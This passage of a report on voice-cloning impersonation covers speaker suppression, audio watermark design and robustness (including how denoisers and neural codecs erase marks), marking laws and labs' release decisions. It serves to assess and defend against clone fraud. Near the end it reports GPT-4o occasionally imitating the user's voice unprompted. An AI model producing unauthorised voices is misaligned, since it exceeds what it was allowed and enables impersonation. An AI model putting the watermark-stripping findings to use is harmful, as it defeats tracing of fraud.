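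When Lertpetchpun and colleagues removed 15 people's voices, a removed speaker's clone still matched its clip better than a permitted speaker's clone matched its own in about a quarter of comparisons, so their description of suppression as effective for up to 15 people is generous. With 100 removed, the clones of permitted speakers also became noticeably worse. The researchers think this happens because the removed voices are close together in the model's representation, so pushing the output away from one can push it towards another.

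They also checked whether the output resembled any other person on the removal list. With 15 people removed, the similarity score for the closest match averaged 0.91, above the encoder's default threshold of 0.86 for treating two recordings as the same speaker. They interpret this as identity leakage, but it may largely reflect chance resemblances that this encoder exaggerates, because the score was also 0.91 when a perfect filter replaced every removed person's clip with a permitted speaker's.

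People absent from the training data were easier to remove, with a separation of 0.99 for one person and 0.81 for 15. Public figures may therefore be among the hardest to remove, because their speeches are probably in many training collections. The developer also needs recordings of everyone it wants to protect, and few of the private people who could be victims of a family emergency scam will have supplied any.

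All these results come from one model and one speaker encoder, without listening tests. The researchers also didn't test whether further training could restore the removed voices. The original StyleTTS2 remains public, so people can still use it even if a later copy is poisoned. Applying the method before a model's first release could help more, but before releasing the model, the developer should train a private copy further on ordinary speech and check whether the removed voices return.

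## Choosing and testing an audio watermark

An audio watermark is an inaudible signal in generated speech that software can find later. Unlike consent checks and speaker poisoning, it can't stop an impersonator from making a clone. It can show that a recording came from a particular company's model, but only if the signal is still detectable and somebody runs the software.

### How an embedder and a detector learn together

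Most recent watermarks use two neural networks. The embedder adds a faint signal to a recording, mostly where louder speech will hide it. The detector scores a recording for the presence of the signal. Some detectors also return a short message, typically of 16 or 32 bits, that identifies the model or the user. AudioSeal, which Meta released in 2024, is the usual standard of comparison. Its detector scores every audio sample, 16,000 per second, so it can show which part of a recording is synthetic. It can also read a 16-bit message.

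The developer trains the two networks together. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, describes a simple version without a message. At each step the embedder makes a marked copy of a recording. The training program puts the original and the copy through the same distortion, and the detector scores both:

loss = (1 − D(original))² + D(marked copy)²

D is the detector's score after the distortion, which should be 1 for unmarked speech and 0 for marked speech. If the unmarked original scores 0.8 and the marked copy 0.3, the loss is 0.04 + 0.09, or 0.13. If the scores improve to 0.95 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.0125. Training adjusts both networks to reduce this loss, so the embedder learns to put the signal where it survives distortion and the detector learns to find it there. Further losses penalise audible changes, because otherwise the embedder could make the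 mark detectable by adding a loud tone.

Training makes a watermark robust only to the distortions the developer includes, and sometimes makes it harder to detect in all other conditions. When Juvela trained a version with one neural codec, EnCodec, as the only distortion, the detector found 99.7% of marked recordings that had passed through EnCodec but only 21% of unprocessed ones.

### Marks added after generation and during it

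The simplest approach is to mark the finished recording. A developer can use the same embedder with any speech model and replace the embedder without retraining the model. AudioSeal works this way, as do two commercial marks, Google's SynthID and Resemble AI's Perth. SynthID converts audio to a spectrogram (a map of its frequencies over time), adds the mark and converts the result back to audio. Both companies say their marks survive common edits such as MP3 compression. The main independent comparisons, discussed below, covered neither mark, so an assessor should ask for access to the detectors and test them.

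Other systems add the mark before the sound exists. *NeuMark-Native* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) alters every layer of a speech model's codec tokens just before the codec's decoder turns them into audio. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) describes a mark that slightly changes the model's odds of picking particular tokens. The detector converts the recording back into tokens and looks for the resulting statistical pattern. In Juvela's system, the codec's decoder adds the mark, so every recording it produces carries it.

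A watermark can also be in the choice of words. *SSTMark* (Chu, Chen and Lu, 2026) detects its mark from a transcript, so the mark can survive any processing that leaves the words recognisable. At a fixed false-alarm rate, it improved average detection over earlier marks by 4.6% for signal-processing edits and 16.9% for compression. The method requires freedom to choose the wording, so it could suit a voice assistant that composes its own replies, but a text-to-speech service would have to alter its customers' scripts to use it.

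### Why 1% false positives is too many

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of unmarked recordings that the detector wrongly flags. To measure detection at a 1% false positive rate, researchers run the detector on unmarked recordings, set the threshold so that 1% of them score above it, and measure the share of marked recordings that score above the same threshold.

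Suppose a telephone company screens 10 million calls a day, of which 1,000 contain marked synthetic speech, and its detector finds 95% of those. The share of alarms that are correct is:

correct share = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of calls with marked speech (0.0001), d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Correct alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
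|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 950 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 950 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 950 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 950 | 90% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, more than 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. The lower rows are optimistic, because a real detector would also miss more marked calls as its threshold rose. Long calls increase the chance of a false alarm. If the detector checked each second of a five-minute call separately, with a false positive rate of 0.1% per second and independent errors, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%, of unmarked calls at least once.

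A watermark detector can have a much lower false positive rate than a synthetic-speech detector, because the developer chooses the signal. If the detector reads random bits from unmarked speech, the chance that they match all of an expected 16-bit message is 1 in 65,536, or 0.0015%. If the detector accepts at least 13 correct bits out of 16, the chance rises to 1.1%. With a 32-bit message, it can accept at least 28 correct bits and still have a false positive rate of about 0.001%. A longer message therefore lets the detector tolerate some damage without many false alarms, but the embedder must hide more information in the same speech. The bits that a detector reads from real unmarked speech may not be random, so developers still need to measure the false positive rate on such speech.

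### How well marks survive processing

Two studies from 2025 compared many watermarks under the same conditions. In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine against 22 kinds of processing in 109 configurations, and none withstood all of them. They measured the share of message bits that the detector recovered correctly, which would be 50% by guessing. For AudioSeal and Timbre, the detector still recovered at least 70% of the bits after noise and MP3 compression. AI systems that regenerate speech did much more damage, and the zero-shot ones reduced all seven watermarks tested against them to about 50%.

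Wen and colleagues also played marked recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. From half a metre away, only Timbre and another mark, WavMark, kept high accuracy, and from 2.5 metres or more, accuracy fell below 60% for most marks. These results are rough because the researchers used only five recordings per mark. The test is relevant to fraud because a victim may record a call as evidence by holding a second phone near the first.

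*Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) measured detection of five watermarks at a 1% false positive rate. For classes with several tests, the table gives the lowest and highest results.

| Processing | AudioSeal | Timbre | MaskMark | WavMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 or Opus compression | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64–79% |
| Light noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 6% |
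| Noise as strong as the speech | 85% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Removal of high frequencies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural codecs (eight) | 0–100% | 1–99% | 3–64% | 0% | 2–69% |
| Denoising | 2–4% | 0–4% | 1–3% | 0% | 0–1% |

Ordinary compression hardly affected four of the marks, but denoising nearly eliminated all five. Each mark is a faint detail, and a neural codec or denoiser can lose it because it rebuilds speech from the features it has learned to treat as important, which may not include the mark. An average across neural codecs can hide these failures. The detector found AudioSeal's mark in every recording after three of the eight codecs, but in at most 1% of recordings after the other five.

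The published rates are probably somewhat higher than a detector would achieve in practice, because O'Reilly and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of processing. When the processing applied to a recording is unknown, the detector has to use one threshold for everything.

### What the 2026 designs improve

One response is to train with more demanding codecs. Juvela trained with two that compress speech very heavily, Mimi and SNAC, and compared the resulting watermark with AudioSeal, again at a 1% false positive rate.

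| Processing | Trained with Mimi and SNAC | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% |
| MP3, Vorbis or Opus compression | 80–97% | 100% |
| Background noise | 89% | 100% |
| Removal of sound above 4,000 hertz | 69% | 100% |
| Room echo | 25% | 82% |
| The two codecs used in training | 80–84% | 1% |
| Other neural codecs | 63–98% | 1–100% |
| Two neural codecs in succession | 51% | 7% |
| Three neural codecs in succession | 22% | 2% |

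The new mark is much more reliable than AudioSeal after neural codecs but less reliable under everything else. An assessor who expects cloned speech to be used over the telephone might choose AudioSeal, while one concerned about files re-encoded with neural codecs and shared might prefer the newer design. Training the new mark with one of the two codecs protected it poorly against the other, so a mark that survives several codecs may not survive an untested one.

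Another response is to put the mark into the features that codecs preserve. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) embeds a 16-bit message in every layer of a codec's internal representation. On a detection measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, NeuMark averaged 0.88 across six neural-codec tests, compared with 0.70 for AudioSeal. Under ordinary signal processing, the averages were 0.98 for NeuMark and 0.93 for AudioSeal. However, NeuMark's score fell to 0.50 with one codec that was not used in its training.

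NeuMark-Native, the version for synthetic speech, was tested at a stricter limit of 0.1% false positives. On the Seed-TTS benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that it detected an average of 91% of marked recordings after ordinary processing and 49% after neural codecs, compared with 92% and 42% for AudioSeal. On audiobook texts, it detected 61% after neural codecs, compared with AudioSeal's 45%. NeuMark-Native thus improved on AudioSeal after neural codecs, but it still missed about half of the marked Seed-TTS recordings.

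Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, put a 32-bit message into the internal representation of a similar network. Giving EnCodec more weight in training raised the share of bits recovered after EnCodec from 78.8% to 97.1%. A detector that requires at least 28 of the 32 bits to match has a false positive rate of about 0.001%. If bit errors were independent, the extra weight would raise that detector's chance of finding the mark from 16% to over 99%. It also lowered sound quality from 3.73 to 3.43 on PESQ, a scale that runs to about 4.5.

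Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, trained their watermark against denoisers as well as neural codecs, and report that it is more robust to both than earlier watermarks. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GAMW*, add a 16-bit message before the final sound wave is generated. The share of the message decoded correctly was 9.2 percentage points higher than with the best earlier watermark after single distortions, and 23.5 points higher after combined ones. Tests that apply one distortion at a time can therefore hide large differences between watermarks.

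The mark in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* survives repeated encoding well. After eight passes through an unfamiliar codec, its detection rate stayed above 50% in 12 of 14 combinations of speech model and codec. It doesn't survive cropping, but marks added after generation do so well. A developer could therefore use both kinds, after checking that the second mark didn't damage the first. If the developer treated either mark as proof, the false positive rate would be up to the sum of the two marks' rates.

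The evidence on whether watermarks in synthetic speech survive phone calls is indirect. AudioSeal's watermark survived compression with Opus, a codec many internet calling apps use, and the loss of high frequencies, which resembles the effect of a traditional phone line. But these were separate tests, and a real call can combine a microphone, noise reduction and more than one codec. Measuring how often a detector finds the watermark at the receiving end would require recordings of actual calls.

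### During a scam call and afterwards

On 14 May, Deborah Del Mastro mistook a voice on the phone for her daughter's. Her phone was not checking for a watermark, and even if the voice had carried a perfect one, she would not have heard it. Her phone or telephone company could have warned her only by running a detector for that watermark during the call.

No single detector covers every company's mark. If a telephone company ran 20 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, together they would wrongly flag about 2% of unmarked calls. Failing to find a mark is also weak evidence that a caller is genuine. Suppose 1% of suspicious calls use a cloned voice, 30% of those clones come from services that mark their speech, and a detector finds 90% of the marks. A call without a detected mark would still have a 0.73% chance of using a cloned voice. A warning system that displayed "no watermark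 found" could do harm if people took the message as reassurance.

Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound Watermark*, mark the genuine caller's speech instead of synthetic speech. The caller's phone emits ultrasound, tracks the caller's mouth movements from the reflections, and uses them to watermark the outgoing speech. An app on the other phone checks that the watermark is present and matches the speech. In clean conditions, the app recognised 93% of genuine speech and wrongly accepted 1% of other speech. When impostor recordings came with ultrasound from a different person saying the same sentence, it wrongly accepted 30% to 37% of them.

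Hao and colleagues used a different setup to test the app with call codecs. With G.711, a standard codec for traditional telephone calls, the app recognised 98% of genuine speech but wrongly accepted 19% of other speech, the same as without a codec. With Opus at 48 kilobits per second, it recognised only 8% and wrongly accepted 50%. Both people on the call also need the app, and a fraudster can explain a missing mark by claiming that the daughter's phone is broken or that a kidnapper has taken it. The method seems better suited to a company whose executives and accounts staff all use the same calling app.

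Some organisations are better placed than the victim to run a detector. A bank could check calls in which someone requests a large transfer. A cloning service could check its consent recordings for other companies' watermarks, which would catch some impersonators who had used a clone from one service to fake consent at another. Banks and cloning services would run far fewer checks than a telephone company, so they would raise fewer false alarms.

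Watermarks are most useful for tracing a recording after a fraud. Investigators need a recording, which they are more likely to have for a voicemail or robocall than for a live call. They can use the watermark to identify which company's model produced the speech, and a message embedded in the watermark can also identify the account. *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) describes a system that gives each registered user a different message without retraining the model. The company could then look up when the account made the recording and who paid for it.

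Identifying a user requires much more accuracy than detecting a mark. At best, the codec-internal design got 97.1% of bits correct. At that rate, all 32 bits would be correct only 39% of the time if errors were independent. Tolerating errors makes false matches more likely. If a company gave random 32-bit messages to a million users and accepted at least 28 matching bits, a random message would match about ten of them. The company can reduce this risk with an error-correcting code, which adds bits so that software can repair mistakes, or by comparing the recording with its logs. Even a correct match proves only which account produced the speech, and a fraudster may have stolen the account or copied somebody else's recording.

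### Why open weights can lose the mark

Open-weight models can lose a watermark for the same reason they can lose a consent check. If a separate program adds the watermark after generation, the model works just as well without that program. A user may even leave it out by accident when moving the model to other software. Wu and colleagues argue for marking speech during generation partly because somebody could omit or bypass the extra step.

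Building the mark into generation helps only if the model can't easily work without the component that adds it. NeuMark-Native trains additional modules and leaves the speech model and codec unchanged, so it is easy to adopt, but the original model still works without those modules. Even if a mark is described as built in, an assessor should therefore ask what happens to it when a user runs the weights with different software.

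A stronger approach is to train the model so that its ordinary output carries the mark. Wen and colleagues give some evidence that this can work. When they trained speech models on recordings marked with Timbre, the models' output carried the message with about 100% accuracy, but the other marks did not carry over this way. A mark in the weights can still fade if somebody trains the model further, so a developer should check for this before release, as with speaker poisoning.

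Preference tuning is also further training, so it could weaken a mark already in the weights. Rewards for similarity, intelligibility and naturalness do nothing to preserve the mark, and it could weaken without changing any of the usual scores. The developer can reduce this risk by adding the mark after tuning, or by making detection part of the tuning objective.

### Testing the mark on the tuned model

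The assessor should test the mark on the exact model the developer plans to release, and fix one threshold before seeing the results. The test first needs a large set of unmarked speech, including telephone calls, several languages and synthetic speech from other companies. The detector must flag none of about 300,000 independent recordings to show that its false positive rate is below 0.001%. Published tests are far too small for this. O'Reilly and colleagues used 200 five-second clips, so a 1% false positive rate allowed only two errors.

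The marked recordings should vary in length, because a fraudster might need only one sentence for a distress call, and a short recording gives the detector less audio to analyze. The assessor should send the recordings through real telephone and internet calls, and also apply simulated processing steps, both individually and in realistic combinations. The assessor should report results for each class separately, along with the share of watermark messages that the detector recovers completely.

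Watermarks can also slightly change the voice. On audiobook texts, NeuMark-Native lowered SIM from 0.425 to 0.413 and predicted naturalness from 3.66 to 3.63. The loss of similarity is small, but larger than the gain Seed-TTS or GLM-TTS made from preference tuning. A developer who compared an unmarked base checkpoint with a marked tuned model could therefore miss some of the uplift, so the comparison should use the same watermark on both models or on neither.

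Listeners should also check the quality of the marked audio. In Juvela's test, 26 listeners compared marked recordings with the originals on a scale from −3 to +3. The version trained with Mimi and SNAC scored −0.09 ± 0.30, and AudioSeal scored −0.14 ± 0.46. Neither result shows an audible loss of quality, but the margins are too wide to rule out a small one.

### Marking laws in late 2026

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The method must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible. The duty also covers open-source systems. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to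 comply. Mistral's hosted Voxtral service, which dates from March, would qualify for the later deadline.

The extra time granted by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, has now run out. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

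A voluntary code of practice suggests how to comply. The final version appeared on 10 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from the picture agency association CEPIC, lists digitally signed metadata (information attached to the file) and an imperceptible watermark as the two main measures. Companies can also keep fingerprints or logs of what they generate. For telephone fraud, the watermark matters more than the metadata because a call transmits the sound without the file.

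According to the media standards body IPTC, companies that sign the code also agree to forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata and, where feasible, to keep existing metadata marks when their systems transform marked content. For open-weight models, the code's first draft suggested putting marks into the weights during training, according to the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The final code recommends building watermarking into the model itself, according to the law firm PLMJ.

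China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to put a hidden label in the file's metadata and encourage them to add a watermark. Synthetic speech that could mislead the public also needs an audible label, such as a spoken notice or a distinctive sound. A provider may supply a recording without the audible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep records for at least six months. Those records could help trace a fraud even if no label survives.

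California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The law requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in generated audio, images and video that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, as far as this is technically feasible and reasonable. They must also offer the public a free detection tool. A provider that licenses its system must require licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the disclosure, and must withdraw the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability. A provider can enforce this with a few business customers, but withdrawing a licence doesn't delete weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

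## What laboratories weighed when they released speech models

Because of the risk of impersonation, some developers kept a voice-cloning model private or published it without the part that processes a reference clip. Others released comparable models without mentioning impersonation in their technical reports. None of the 13 releases compared below has a published estimate of how much preference tuning adds to the risk.

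### Thirteen releases compared

In the table, "misuse discussed" covers any mention of impersonation or abuse, however short. "Misuse tested" requires a published experiment, for example on whether the clones deceive listeners or whether a detector can recognise them.

| Model | Tuned on similarity | Misuse discussed | Misuse tested | Safeguards stated | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
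| Voicebox (Meta, 2023) | None described | Yes | Detector for its own output | Model and code withheld | No |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, 2024) | Not disclosed | Yes | None published | Vetted partners, speaker consent, watermark, monitoring | No |
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, 2024) | None described | Yes | None published | Model withheld | No |
| Seed-TTS (ByteDance, 2024) | Yes | Yes | None published | Speaker checks, watermarks | No |
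| MegaTTS 3 (ByteDance, 2025) | None described | Briefly | None published | Encoder withheld, submitted clips screened | Partly |
| Kyutai TTS (Kyutai, 2025) | None described | Yes | None published | Voice encoder withheld | Partly |
| VibeVoice (Microsoft, 2025) | None described | Yes | None published | Spoken disclaimer, watermark, logging | Yes, then partly withdrawn |
| GLM-TTS (Zhipu AI, 2025) | Yes | Not in report | None published | None in report | Yes |
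| Qwen3-TTS (Alibaba, 2026) | Rewards not specified | Not in report | None published | None in report | Yes |
| Voxtral TTS (Mistral, 2026) | Yes | On model card only | None published | Terms of use | Partly |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS (Alibaba, 2026) | Yes | Not in report | None published | None in report | None announced in report |
| FireRedTTS3 (FireRedTeam, 2026) | None described | Briefly | None published | Usage rules, abuse reports | Yes |
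| Tenlai-TTS 2.0 (Tencent, 2026) | Yes | Not in report | None published | None in report | None announced in report |

Of the five models tuned with a reward for similarity, only Seed-TTS has a technical report that discusses misuse, and it discusses the misuse of the model as a whole rather than the effect of its tuning. One reason may be that developers felt less need to justify releasing another cloning model, since by 2026 anyone could already download a capable one.

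Some of the reports that ignore misuse still contain measurements needed to assess its risk. *Voxtral TTS* reports that DPO hardly changed speaker similarity, although raising it was one of the aims. It omits the scores for brevity, so outsiders can't check whether similarity changed more in some languages than in others. Gao and colleagues list Tenlai-TTS's speaker similarity after each training stage, so readers can separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of earlier training.

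Xiang and colleagues tested conditions that an impersonator would face, using 894 test cases with noisy, echoing or unclear reference clips (the unclear ones were mostly of telephone quality). With those, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS scored 0.765 for similarity, against 0.471 for ElevenLabs v3, and had an error rate of 1.6%. The researchers present this as robustness for customers with poor recordings, but the result applies equally to an impersonator who has only a voicemail greeting to copy. The researchers caution that similarity is a rough measure here because no clean recordings of the same speech exist.

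For its listening test, Mistral cloned the voices of two "recognized speakers" in each language. *Voxtral TTS* doesn't mention whether the speakers had consented.

### Assessments that may exist unpublished

A company may have made an assessment that it left out of its technical report. Researchers write these reports for other researchers, while a separate legal or safety team may decide on the release. The company may also keep test results private because they would show impersonators which safeguards fail.

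The Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu AI and ByteDance may have security assessments they haven't published. China's rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require companies that offer tools for generating or editing human voices to carry out or commission such an assessment. The assessments need not measure the added risk of impersonation, and a company could satisfy a general security review without comparing a model before and after tuning.

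A list of safeguards is not evidence that anyone tested them. ByteDance, OpenAI and Microsoft all described safeguards for models in the table, but none published how often those safeguards stopped an impersonator. Only Meta published a relevant experiment, and it studied detection rather than deception.

### Models kept private

Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 as a model that could copy a voice from two seconds of speech. It published the method but withheld the model and code, citing the risk of misuse. Its researchers also reported a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech. Detectors trained on one generator often fail on another, however, so the classifier offered little protection against similar models from elsewhere.

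In October 2024, F5-TTS, which Xiang and colleagues place in the same family as Voicebox, was released with downloadable weights. Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox therefore delayed public access to this kind of model by 16 months at most. It had less effect on access to voice cloning in general because other open cloning models already existed. Meta moved towards controlled access in late 2023, when it announced a successor, Audiobox, with a public demo that required visitors to read aloud a frequently changing phrase before they could add a voice.

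Microsoft's researchers presented VALL-E 2 in June 2024 and reported that it matched human recordings on two standard test sets. They called it purely a research project and said they had no plans to put it in a product or widen public access. They warned that it could be used to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular speaker, and wrote that any real-world use should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a detector for synthetic speech. VALL-E 2 has stayed private, but 14 months after presenting it, Microsoft published the weights of another voice-cloning model, VibeVoice. Furu Wei is an author of both papers. Microsoft's caution evidently applied to VALL-E 2 alone and was not a lasting company policy.

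In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from a 15-second clip. The company had already used it for the preset voices in its products. OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to custom voices and held back a wider release, noting that the risks were especially serious in an election year. Partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it. It urged banks to phase out voice authentication for account access and proposed a list of prominent people whose voices services should refuse to copy.

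Since then, OpenAI has opened custom voices to eligible customers, who must supply a recorded consent sentence. It has not published the weights, so it can still change the rules, suspend a customer or replace the model. Microsoft could no longer do these things once people had downloaded VibeVoice.

ByteDance also kept Seed-TTS private, but it published the test set used to measure similarity for most of the models in the table. Its technical report of June 2024 described two safeguards in related products. One checked the spoken words and the speaker's timbre, and was meant to ensure that a submitted recording contained only an authorised user's voice. The other was a set of watermarks, such as those in a video's background and written description, neither of which would be present in a telephone call. ByteDance now sells voice cloning through its cloud business, Volcano Engine.

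### Models released without an encoder

Some developers have published a model without the encoder that processes reference clips, so people can generate speech only in voices the developer has already encoded.

ByteDance released MegaTTS 3 in March 2025 without the encoder needed to clone a voice from a new clip, citing security. Users could submit clips, and the developers would return the encoded version if they found no safety problem. About four months later, in July 2025, an outside developer published a compatible encoder, which restored cloning from any clip. *GLM-TTS Technical Report* lists MegaTTS 3 as not open source, although people could clone voices with it without ByteDance's approval after July.

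Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, released a speech model in July 2025 but withheld the voice encoder needed to clone voices. Its stated aim was to ensure that people's voices would be cloned only with their consent. Kyutai instead offered a library of encoded voices from research datasets and volunteers. In January 2026 it released Pocket TTS, a much smaller model that runs on an ordinary laptop, and included cloning. Users must accept terms that forbid cloning without consent before they can download that version. A version without cloning is also available.

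Voxtral is harder to classify because *Voxtral TTS* announces the release of the model weights without mentioning that they lack the codec's encoder. Mistral may have withheld the encoder for safety. It may also have done so for business reasons, since anyone who wants another voice is sent to Mistral's paid platform. An assessor can count the missing encoder as a safeguard for as long as it works, but shouldn't cite it as proof that Mistral considered impersonation.

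The omission also prevents outsiders from using the downloaded weights to measure how well Voxtral clones a new voice. They would have to test the hosted service, where settings and safeguards may differ. They also can't compare the model with the checkpoint before DPO, which Mistral hasn't released.

The MegaTTS 3 case suggests that withholding an encoder delays misuse. It stops people who lack the skill or patience to replace the encoder, and they may include many ordinary fraudsters. That protection lasts until someone publishes a replacement that everyone else can use.

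### VibeVoice: released, then partly withdrawn

Microsoft is the clearest example of a company changing its mind after release. Its VibeVoice model can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers, copying each voice from a reference clip. In *VibeVoice Technical Report*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2025) named impersonation, fraud and disinformation as risks. They recommended the model for research only and told users not to use its output to mislead, but they reported no test of whether it could deceive anyone.

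Microsoft's release of VibeVoice came with more safeguards than most. *VibeVoice 1.5B*, the model card for the smaller version, describes a spoken disclaimer in every recording, an inaudible watermark, and logging of requests in hashed form (converted to codes that hide their content) to look for patterns of abuse. *vibevoice-models*, a page that quotes Microsoft's model cards, lists uses that Microsoft ruled out, such as impersonation without explicit, recorded consent and removal of the watermark or disclaimer. Logging would not detect a fraudster who runs the weights on a private computer.

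Microsoft released its speech model VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, according to the project's GitHub page (*VibeVoice*, 2025). On 5 September, the company announced that it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. It didn't say whether those uses involved fraud, unwanted imitations of celebrities or something else.

Microsoft (2025) at first wrote in its announcement that it had disabled the project until it was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could meet that standard for weights that people had already downloaded. Microsoft later revised the announcement to say only that it had removed the text-to-speech code.

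The withdrawal was also incomplete. The project page still links to the smaller model's weights, although it marks the online demonstration as disabled. *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of the project's documentation, marks the larger model's weights as disabled. The larger model imitated voices better. On long conversations, Peng and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.692 for the larger model and 0.548 for the smaller one. The 0.144 difference is more than three times the largest gain from preference tuning reported earlier, so it was reasonable to prioritize withdrawing the larger model.

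Microsoft withdrew the larger VibeVoice model too late to remove it from circulation. The licence lets people redistribute the model, and *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* still offers it in a format that works with a popular software library. The withdrawal ended Microsoft's own distribution and may have stopped some casual users, but there is no public evidence on how much misuse it prevented.

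In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller, faster model, VibeVoice-Realtime, but didn't let users supply their own voice clips. It provided the voices already encoded, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. Two weeks later it added voices in nine languages and 11 English voice styles. After first trying full release, Microsoft had adopted roughly the approach Kyutai used in July.

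### Open weights with a warning, or without one

FireRedTeam, a research group at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, published a voice-cloning model for 24 languages in August 2026. In the model card, *FireRedTTS3* (2026), the group reserves cloning for academic research, forbids illegal use and asks people to report abuse. But it also offers the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, so a company that wanted to sell cloned voices could point to the licence. Neither set of terms would deter a fraudster. An abuse report might alert FireRedTeam to a problem, but the group couldn't disable copies that people had already downloaded.

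Alibaba used the same licence for Qwen3-TTS. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* lists ten models, five of which can clone a voice from a clip. The other five speak in preset voices or create a new voice from a written description. Alibaba could have published only those five and kept cloning on its own servers, where it could check users. The report announces the release of all the models and gives no reason for treating cloning like any other feature.

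The names of these models could also mislead an assessor. Four of the five versions that clone voices have "Base" in their names, but they don't appear to be base checkpoints in the sense used here. According to the report, one of these "Base" models owes its results to post-training, which included DPO on human preferences and then rule-based rewards. Comparing it with a later version would not measure any uplift from those stages. An outsider would need the checkpoint from before DPO, which isn't among the ten.

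Zhipu AI may have made such a comparison possible. *GLM-TTS Technical Report* marks both GLM-TTS and the version tuned with GRPO as open source. If both sets of weights are available, anyone can run the uplift protocol on them without Zhipu AI's help. Publishing both would add little risk, because the tuned model's English similarity score is only 0.009 higher than the untuned model's. It would also give assessors a pair of models that most companies don't release.

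### Impersonation in safety frameworks

Many large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which name the dangers they track, set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards required at each one. The table covers five as they stood in 2025. Companies revise them often, so an assessor should check for a newer version.

| Framework | Dangers with thresholds | Closest to voice impersonation |
|---|---|---|
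| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research | Harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Large-scale fraud and scams |
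| Microsoft, February 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | None |

None of the five tracks voice impersonation as a separate danger. Meta comes closest, because its cyber category includes widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. But its most serious rating requires that a model "uniquely enable" the harm, which a speech model would rarely do when criminals can already download several others. Google DeepMind's manipulation category covers models that change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A cloned voice could contribute to that, but a model could imitate a voice perfectly without being skilled at persuasion.

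The omission is easier to understand given the scale of harm these frameworks address. OpenAI reserves its thresholds for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The FBI put all AI-related losses in 2025 at $893 million. Actual losses were probably higher, and voice cloning caused an unknown share of them, but they would have to be hundreds of times the FBI's figure to meet OpenAI's economic threshold. Telephone impersonation is also an old crime, and OpenAI looks for dangers that are new.

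As a result, no threshold in these frameworks requires a company to measure impersonation when it tunes a speech model. Microsoft's framework would not have required such a test before the company released VibeVoice. Companies instead handle impersonation through product rules, and they rarely publish the tests they run under those rules or the results.

### What system cards report

OpenAI's system cards, which describe the risks and tests of particular models, have covered voice imitation in more detail than its framework does. The August 2024 card for GPT-4o, a model that can listen and speak, lists "unauthorized voice generation" as a risk. During testing, the model had occasionally begun to speak in a voice resembling the user's without being asked.

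OpenAI post-trained the model to make it less likely to speak in an unapproved voice. In the training examples, the ideal answer was always in one of the approved voices, which professional actors had recorded. A separate classifier checked the output as the model produced it and stopped the conversation if the voice didn't match the approved one. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages.

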